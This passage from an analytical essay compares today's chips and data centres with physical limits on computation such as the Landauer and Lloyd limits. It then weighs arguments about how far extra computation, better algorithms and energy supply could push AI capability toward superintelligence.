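*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) puts the brain far closer to the physical limit. It estimates a maximum of 6.24 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and assumes that each one erases 128 bits, the size of two double-precision numbers. Under the Landauer limit, erasing that many bits takes at least 2.4 watts, and the brain spends about 3 watts on computing and communicating. The match depends on the 128-bit assumption. If each operation erased 10 bits, the limit would be 0.19 watts, and there is little reason to think the brain works in double precision. Ho and colleagues cite estimates of about 4 bits.

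### One kilogram of matter

To compare today's computers with Lloyd's speed limits, we need a present-day speed in elementary operations per second. One Rubin GPU performs 1.75 × 10¹⁶ 8-bit arithmetic operations per second. At 240 gates each, that is 4.2 × 10¹⁸ elementary operations per second. We assume the GPU has a mass of one kilogram. If its mass were ten times larger, its distance from the limits would grow by one order of magnitude, which hardly matters here.

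The first six rows of the table compare energy per 8-bit arithmetic operation, and the last three compare elementary operations per second in one kilogram.

| Machine or limit | Value | Ratio to today | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Energy per arithmetic operation* | | | |
| Vera Rubin rack, 2026 | 1.8 × 10⁻¹³ J | 1 | 0 |
| Human brain | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ J | 9 | 1 (−1 to 3) |
| Floor for conventional transistors | 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ J | 210 | 2.3 (1.6 to 3.0) |
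| 240 gates that each discard 100 kT | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁶ J | 1,800 | 3.3 |
| Landauer limit, 240 bits erased | 6.9 × 10⁻¹⁹ J | 260,000 | 5.4 |
| Landauer limit, 10 bits erased | 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 6.3 million | 6.8 |
| *Speed of one kilogram* | | | |
| Rubin GPU, 2026 | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ per second | 1 | 0 |
| Lloyd's ordinary matter | 10⁴⁰ per second | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 21.4 |
| Ultimate laptop | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ per second | 1.3 × 10³² | 32.1 |

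A large data centre drawing one gigawatt provides a check on the energy rows of the table. At 300 kelvin, that power is enough to erase 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits per second, or to perform 3.5 × 10²⁸ arithmetic operations per second if each erases 10 bits. A gigawatt of Rubin racks performs 5.6 × 10²¹ operations per second, 6.3 million times fewer, which matches the table.

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the largest data centres are approaching a gigawatt, and the most powerful has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. That is about 1.5 × 10²¹ 16-bit operations per second. If each operation erased 16 bits at the Landauer limit, that data centre's arithmetic would take about 70 watts.

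A kilogram of ordinary matter running at Lloyd's limit would need to be almost perfectly reversible. If each of its 10⁴⁰ operations per second erased one bit at room temperature, it would give off 2.9 × 10¹⁹ watts, about 170 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The Sun's entire output could power the erasures of only about 13,000 tonnes of such matter.

### Which limit engineers will meet first

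Chip-design researcher Igor Markov argued in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) that limits like Lloyd's are "too loose to obstruct the performance of practical computers". He contrasted them with the semiconductor industry's consensus at the time that Moore's law would last only another 10 to 20 years, for technical and economic reasons.

Even predictions about the closer limits have been wrong in both directions. By a standard rule of optics, chipmakers' 193-nanometre lasers shouldn't have been able to draw features 65 nanometres wide. Engineers distorted the stencils to compensate for the blur and went on to make 14-nanometre chips with the same light. But the industry also expected processors to reach 10 gigahertz with its 45-nanometre process, and they reached only 3 to 4.

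Markov thought that communication was the tightest general limit. If a calculation takes T steps on one processor, spreading it over a flat grid of processors can cut the time to about the cube root of T at best, because signals travel at a limited speed. A three-dimensional grid can cut it to about the fourth root. A trillion-step calculation would therefore take at least about 10,000 steps on a flat chip and 1,000 in a solid block, however many processors were added. Wires were already the larger burden in practice. Between 50 and 80 per cent of the gates in high-performance chips only boosted signals along them.

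In 2018, Frank estimated that conventional scaling had about ten years left at best, because smaller transistors leak more and weaker signals are more vulnerable to thermal noise. He also argued that no other irreversible technology could be much more energy-efficient than the best conventional transistors. The table supports this second claim, since a chip whose gates discard 100 kT each is only about eight times better than the floor that Ho and colleagues estimated. To get much closer to the Landauer limit, a machine has to recover its signal energy.

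Frank attributed the slow progress of reversible computing partly to the rapid improvement of conventional chips. Through the 1990s and early 2000s, any new technology had to beat the conventional chips that would exist by the time it was ready. An end to conventional scaling would remove that obstacle. Funders of basic science also often found the work too practical, while industry found it too radical.

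Whether that end has arrived depends on what we measure. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the growth in AI hardware's energy efficiency at roughly 40 per cent a year. But at 16 bits, one Rubin GPU performs about 1.7 × 10¹² operations per joule, only about 1.2 times the H100's 1.4 × 10¹². Three years of growth at 40 per cent would have multiplied efficiency by 2.7. This comparison somewhat understates Rubin's improvement, because its designers built it for lower precision, where its gains are larger. Even so, designers can't keep cutting precision for long, because 4-bit numbers leave little more to cut.

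The estimate of 200-fold headroom also assumes progress that the industry doesn't forecast. At the midpoints of the model's ranges, the voltage falls from about 0.7 volts to 0.25, the capacitance per metre of wire falls by a factor of three, and the wire per transistor shrinks from about 240 nanometres to 50. Together these changes would cut the energy lost in wires about 130-fold. But the capacitance per metre has not improved since at least 2007, and the industry's 2022 roadmap expected no improvement for another 15 years. With the roadmap's figures for voltage and transistor spacing, the energy per wire would fall only about 1.7-fold by 2037. So Ho and colleagues may be right about what physics allows, even if Frank is right about what manufacturers will achieve.

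If efficiency kept improving by 40 per cent a year, conventional chips would reach the estimated floor in about 16 years, or 11 to 21 years allowing for one standard deviation. The supply of electricity could become a constraint sooner. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. With efficiency growing 1.4-fold a year, the power those chips need grows about 1.8-fold. Forethought estimated in 2025 that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity and that this share could perhaps rise a hundredfold. At 1.8-fold a year, that rise would take eight years.

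Energy has been a minor expense for chip buyers. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100, at $30,000, would use about $3,000 of electricity in five years. That gives a power premium, Frank and Ammer's measure of energy cost relative to hardware cost, of about 0.1 before cooling, far too low to justify running ten times as many reversible chips at a tenth of the speed. But each data centre has a fixed supply of power, however cheap it is. NVIDIA now sells software that shifts unused power between racks so that operators can fit up to 40 per cent more GPUs on the same supply.

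Forethought estimated how far computing could grow if AI systems took over chip design and manufacture. Chips could improve by about two orders of magnitude with present technology, or about six if they approached the Landauer limit. Production could grow by about five more orders of magnitude with the solar energy that reaches the Earth, and by a further nine with all the energy the Sun emits. Hardware alone could therefore increase computing by 11 orders of magnitude on Earth and by 20 with all the Sun's energy. Forethought described its work as a rough research note and said that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before computing reached any physical limit.

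The figure of six assumes that each arithmetic operation erases only 10 bits. It falls to about five with 240 bits, and to about three without energy recovery. But arithmetic may not be the only way to run a neural network. *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks* describes a machine that would do the multiplications through its own physics. Its minimum energy would grow with the number of neurons in a layer rather than the number of connections, which is 10,000 to 100,000 times as large. Forethought also acknowledged that reversible computing could raise the ceiling further.

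### Lloyd's 250 years

Lloyd ended his paper on the ultimate laptop by estimating how long Moore's law would take to reach that machine's speed. He put a computer of 2000 at 10¹⁰ operations per second, about 40 orders of magnitude slower. That gap is 133 doublings, which at two years each would take 266 years, and he rounded this to 250. Markov gives the figure as 150 years. Lloyd thought it highly unlikely that the trend would continue that long.

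Lloyd's figure of 10¹⁰ is not comparable with the elementary operations in the table, so we update the calculation from his generous 2002 count instead. By that count, an ordinary one-gigahertz computer performed about 10¹⁴ elementary operations per second, 36.7 orders of magnitude below the limit. The gap is now 32.1 orders of magnitude. It narrowed slightly faster than it would have with one doubling every two years, but the Rubin GPU uses far more power than a computer did in 2002. At one doubling every two years, closing the rest of the gap would take another 213 years.

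Heat would interrupt the trend much sooner. At room temperature, 2.3 kilowatts is enough for at most 8 × 10²³ bit erasures per second. If each elementary operation erased one bit, a GPU with that power could become only about 190,000 times as fast as today's, which is fewer than 18 doublings, or 35 years.

Any further progress at the same power would need reversible logic. A one-kilogram machine running on 2.3 kilowatts could reach Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter only if it lost no more than 2.3 × 10⁻³⁷ joules per operation. Each operation would need about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules to run fast enough, so the machine would have to recover all but about one part in 7 × 10¹⁷ of that energy.

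## What more computation would buy in intelligence

Exhaustive search, trying every possible answer until one works, is the simplest way to turn computation into answers. It needs no insight into the problem, so it shows what speed alone can do.

Lloyd's ultimate laptop performs 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. If testing a string of bits took only one operation, the laptop could test every string of 168 bits in a second. At eight bits per character, that is every possible text of 21 characters. But each extra bit doubles the number of strings, so running for a year would add only 25 bits. The universe can have performed at most 10¹²⁰ operations since the big bang, enough to test every string of about 399 bits, or just under 50 characters.

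A Rubin GPU performs about 4 × 10¹⁸ elementary operations per second, so by the same reckoning it could cover nearly 62 bits in a second. The ultimate laptop, 32 orders of magnitude faster, could cover only 107 more bits, or about 13 characters.

Many everyday problems have far more possible answers than could have been checked by now, even if the whole universe were a computer. A van with 100 deliveries, for example, can make them in about 10¹⁵⁸ different orders. Ordinary computers routinely find the shortest route through 100 places, but only because their programs use a better method, which rules out huge groups of routes at once.

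### What quantum search changes

A quantum computer can find one string among N in about √N steps, so it can search strings twice as long as a classical computer can in the same number of steps. If the ultimate laptop could take all its steps one after another, it could search all 337-bit strings in a second. Riedinger's energy limit gives 338 bits for a search with a kilogram's entire energy available for one second.

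The laptop can't take its steps one after another, however. Its speed comes from 2 × 10³¹ bits that all flip at once, and quantum search gains little from working in parallel. If 100 quantum computers each search a hundredth of the strings, each needs a tenth of the steps, because the square root of a hundredth is a tenth, so together they are only ten times as fast as one. If the laptop divided its memory into groups of 225 bits, and each group completed a search step in the time one bit takes to flip, the groups together would cover strings of about 225 bits in a second, only 57 bits more than with ordinary search. For the whole universe, quantum search could at best double the 399 bits to 797.

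These figures apply to searches that learn nothing from a wrong guess, so they don't show that hard problems have no fast solution. Nobody knows whether a fast general method exists for a large class of problems whose answers are easy to check, a question known as P versus NP. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, that such limits often describe only the worst case, and that approximate methods can do well with far less computation.

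They also note that brute-force search fails on nearly every realistic problem, including chess. Progress came from searching more cleverly, for example by estimating how good a chess position is without playing the game to the end. They list among AI's recent achievements a proof that the equations of fluid flow, with an outside force added, can produce infinite speeds in a finite time. The proof is far longer than 50 characters, so a search through all possible texts would not have reached it.

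### How performance grows with computation

AI developers use computation to train a model and then to run it, which they call *inference*. More training computation has improved models fairly predictably. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. After adjusting for developer and release date, they found that ten times as much training computation multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. At that rate, a model that answered half of the questions correctly would reach 69 per cent with ten times the computation, 83 per cent with a hundred times and 91 per cent with a thousand times.

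The gains shrink with each step when measured in percentage points but stay the same when measured in odds. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, finds the same ambiguity in chess. Chess programs' ratings have risen roughly in a straight line, but the usual rating scale is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Since there is no agreed scale for intelligence, we can't tell from the data whether its returns to computation are diminishing.

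MMLU-Pro also has a maximum score, so if the trend in scores continued, the test would stop distinguishing between models long before hardware grew by the 11 orders of magnitude that Forethought considered possible on Earth. Over that much growth, the odds of a correct answer would rise about 6,000-fold, and the model that began at 50 per cent would score 99.98 per cent.

### How much came from better algorithms

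Better algorithms let a model reach the same performance with less computation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts this improvement at two- to sixfold a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from three- to sixtyfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also puts growth in the computation used to train the largest models at fivefold a year.

Mertens and colleagues found that scale mattered much more than algorithms for the best models. Training computation at the frontier grew about 5,000-fold over the period they studied, while algorithmic progress shared across the industry was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase. Scale accounted for 77 per cent of the top model's performance at the start of the period and 88 per cent at the end. Algorithms made more difference to small models. Among the major developers, the computation needed to score 15 per cent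 fell 50-fold.

Their data end in March 2025, and they calculated training computation only from a model's size and the amount of text it learned from. Genewein and colleagues report that later stages of training, in which models practise tasks and learn from rewards, have since begun to cost more than the initial training on text, so the balance between scale and algorithms may have changed.

The effects of better algorithms and more computation are also hard to separate. An earlier study estimated that algorithms made the training of language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed recent innovations from a small model and could explain less than a tenfold gain. They then trained models of different sizes using the *transformer*, the design behind today's language models,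 and the older design it replaced. The transformer needed about an eighth of the computation to reach an easy accuracy target and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one.

The transformer's advantage therefore grew with scale. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 2023 levels of computation and could explain a gain of about 3,400-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of that gain came from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and training data, which also matters more at larger scales. If they are right, slower growth in computing would slow algorithmic progress too. But they extrapolated a long way, since their largest models had only 29 million adjustable numbers.

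A model can also use more computation while it runs, by reasoning longer or trying several solutions. The evaluator METR measured how much this helps AI agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) concludes from METR's results that extra inference computation does little at present to speed up AI research.

If performance depends mainly on scale, energy could limit it within a decade. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) projects how large the biggest training runs will be in 2035. Its most optimistic scenario, tenfold growth a year, would require at least 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations per joule, about 200 times the most that Ho and colleagues estimate conventional transistors could achieve, even with 4-bit numbers. Its two slower scenarios remain feasible.

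### One fast mind or many

Extra computation could make a mind faster, make it larger, or produce more minds. The speed of light sets speed against size. Suppose that a person's thought takes a tenth of a second, and that each thought in an artificial mind needs one signal to cross from one side to the other. Its size then determines how fast it can think:

| Width of the mind | Time for light to cross | Fastest possible speed, compared with a person |
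|---|---|---|
| 10 centimetres | 0.3 nanoseconds | 300 million times faster |
| 30 metres | 100 nanoseconds | 1 million times faster |
| The Earth | 0.04 seconds | About twice as fast |
| The Earth's orbit | 17 minutes | 10,000 times slower |

A large mind can avoid waiting for signals to cross it by letting its distant parts think separately and exchange results only occasionally, but it would then be more like an organisation than a single thinker. The ultimate laptop would already face this delay at a width of ten centimetres, because its bits flip much faster than signals can cross it. Beyond a certain size, extra computing power is therefore most useful to many loosely connected minds.

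In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Hutter doubted that adding minds would reliably add intelligence. He accepted that a larger society invents more per year and that an ant colony seems cleverer than an ant, but he saw no clear link between the number of people involved in a decision and its quality. Genewein and colleagues expect more from adding artificial minds, which can copy themselves with everything they have learned and share new experience directly. They find it hard to believe that millions of fast, human-level systems would not amount to superintelligence.

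*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models how much extra copies of an AI could achieve in AI research if they could do only some of the tasks. Human researchers would concentrate on the remaining tasks, which would limit total output. In this model, an unlimited number of copies would raise research output only about sixfold if AI could do half of the tasks, and about 370-fold if it could do 90 per cent. These figures depend on Tadepalli's estimate of how easily progress on one task can make up for a lack of progress on another.

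Faster thinking has a similar limitation. Hutter pointed out that if a mind and its surroundings speed up together, nothing changes from the mind's point of view. If only the mind speeds up, it has more time to think about each observation, but the wait for the next one seems longer. To a mind running a million times faster than ours, a one-day experiment would seem to take about 2,700 years.

### The case that the limits leave room far above us

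The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an artificial mind might think up to a million times faster than a human, according to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018). In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimates that the brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ calculations per second, and he doubts that people with such limited brains can imagine our future civilisation. Even if the brain performs 10¹⁹ calculations per second and each takes 1,000 elementary operations, the ultimate laptop would be as fast as 5 × 10²⁸ brains.

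Even without the ultimate laptop or reversible computing, a one-gigawatt data centre could perform about 10²⁴ 8-bit arithmetic operations per second if conventional chips reached the minimum energy per operation that Ho and colleagues estimated. By Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ operations per second for a human brain, that would match the computation of about a billion people.

The argument that more computation would produce greater than human intelligence also needs two other premises. Someone has to find software that uses arithmetic about as well as the brain does, and there have to be abilities well above ours that further computation can reach. The distance to the physical limits shows only that hardware is unlikely to stop progress near the human level, and doesn't support either premise.

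### The case that energy stops superintelligence early

Stiefel and Coggan (2023) reach the opposite conclusion in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*. They multiply four numbers: the brain's power of 12 watts, how many times less efficient computers are than brains, the number of people the machine must outthink, and the margin by which it must outthink them. They set the margin at three because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of ours.

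Their efficiency factor comes from the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, which simulated 10 million mouse neurons in biological detail. The supercomputer used 270 kilowatts and took more than eight hours to simulate one second. Scaling this up to a human brain, they estimate that computers are 2.7 × 10¹³ times less efficient than the brain. By this estimate, outthinking one person would take about 10¹⁵ watts, and outthinking all eight billion people would take about 8 × 10²⁴ watts. Power stations in the United States can generate about 10¹² watts.

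The paper's arithmetic contains a mistake. By its own figures, one second of simulated human thought takes 7.8 × 10¹³ joules and the brain uses 12, a ratio of 6.5 × 10¹², which is about a quarter of the ratio the paper uses. Correcting the mistake doesn't make superintelligence feasible, because even the easier target would still need about 200 times the capacity of all American power stations.

The more serious question is whether a machine has to simulate neurons at all. Stiefel and Coggan argue that equal intelligence requires equally complex computation, which clever programs can't replace. They allow that leaving out biological detail might cut the computation by a factor of 1,000. But simulating a device in detail can take vastly more computation than doing its job. Simulating every electron in a pocket calculator, for example, would take far more than adding two numbers. AI systems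 have also proved difficult theorems since 2023 without simulating a brain.

Using Carlsmith's estimate instead of the simulation gives a very different result. At 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second, matching one brain on a Rubin rack would take about 180 watts. At 10²¹, which Carlsmith thought would very probably be enough, it would take about 180 megawatts, well within the capacity of a large data centre.

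The energy argument is stronger against a machine that has to outthink everyone at once. With today's chips and Carlsmith's central estimate, three times the computation of eight billion brains would take about 4 × 10¹² watts, more than three times the American generating capacity. With chips at the conventional floor, it would take about 20 gigawatts. But a superintelligence may not have to match the sum of all human brains, and Stiefel and Coggan accept that ten people don't think ten times as well as one. Genewein and colleagues would require it to outperform tens of thousands of experts working together for ten years, in perhaps a tenth of the time. For 50,000 experts, that comes to about 90 megawatts with today's chips.

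Stiefel and Coggan did not claim that superintelligence is impossible in principle, and they suggested that computers modelled more closely on biology might achieve it. Their conclusion about existing chips assumes that intelligence needs nearly all of the brain's biological complexity. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a more modest argument about energy without that assumption. It points out that shortages of power, cooling and data centres could hold back AI well before any fundamental limit does, because construction takes time. Such shortages would delay superintelligence, perhaps considerably, but would not limit how far it could eventually go.

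### The case that intelligence levels off for other reasons

Intelligence might also have an upper limit that more hardware could not raise. Hutter's simplest example is a world consisting only of noughts and crosses. The perfect strategy is easy to learn, so a faster player could finish its games sooner but could not play better. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but no practical computer could find it, so more computation still helps.

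Hutter and his colleague Shane Legg had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their measure scores an agent between 0 and 1 by averaging its success over all environments that a computer could simulate, with more weight on the simpler ones. AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable explanation of what it observes, gets the highest possible score. No computer can run AIXI, but programs can come closer and closer to it.

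Even if intelligence scores have a maximum, progress might not feel limited. Hutter suggested that near the maximum, a tiny advantage might decide which of two competing agents wins. The score's scale is also partly a matter of choice. As a chess program approaches perfect play, its score I approaches 1, but the rescaled score 1/(1 − I) grows without limit. Ord's example is the average time a system runs before it makes a mistake, which becomes infinite when the system reaches 100 per cent reliability at one kind of task, even if it lacks many other abilities.

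Hutter doubted that humans are close to the maximum possible intelligence but could not rule it out. He noted that humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster, and saw no good reason to think that evolution had stopped near the maximum.

Progress might stall even if intelligence far above ours is possible. Hutter borrows a list of possible obstacles from the philosopher David Chalmers. Humans might be unable to design anything more intelligent than themselves, each improvement might make the next one harder, or gains in one ability might not carry over to others. If one generation of machines were 10 per cent better than its designers, the next 5 per cent better, and each later gain half the one before, the total gain would never exceed about 21 per cent. Disasters could also stop progress, as could reluctance to build such machines, which both Hutter and Chalmers thought the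 most likely obstacle, though not a very likely one.

Thorstad, another philosopher, argues that diminishing returns are normal in research. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper adds that there can be bottlenecks, where one component that is hard to improve slows down all the others. Tadepalli tried to measure whether AI research escapes diminishing returns when hardware is fixed. In his model, progress keeps accelerating only if doubling research effort more than doubles both the work that AI can do with the same hardware and the limit set by the tasks it can't do. His central estimates were 1.07 doublings for the first and 3.45 for the second. The first is so close to one that progress kept accelerating in only 49 per cent of his simulations.

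Tadepalli's model leaves out the computation needed for experiments and for training new models, which could slow progress further. Ord adds that each round of improvement takes some minimum time, however clever the researchers are. He thinks AI research could speed up greatly as machines take over, then grow exponentially at that faster rate, and finally level off. It might level off because of the hardware, or earlier because of the training data or the limits of neural networks.
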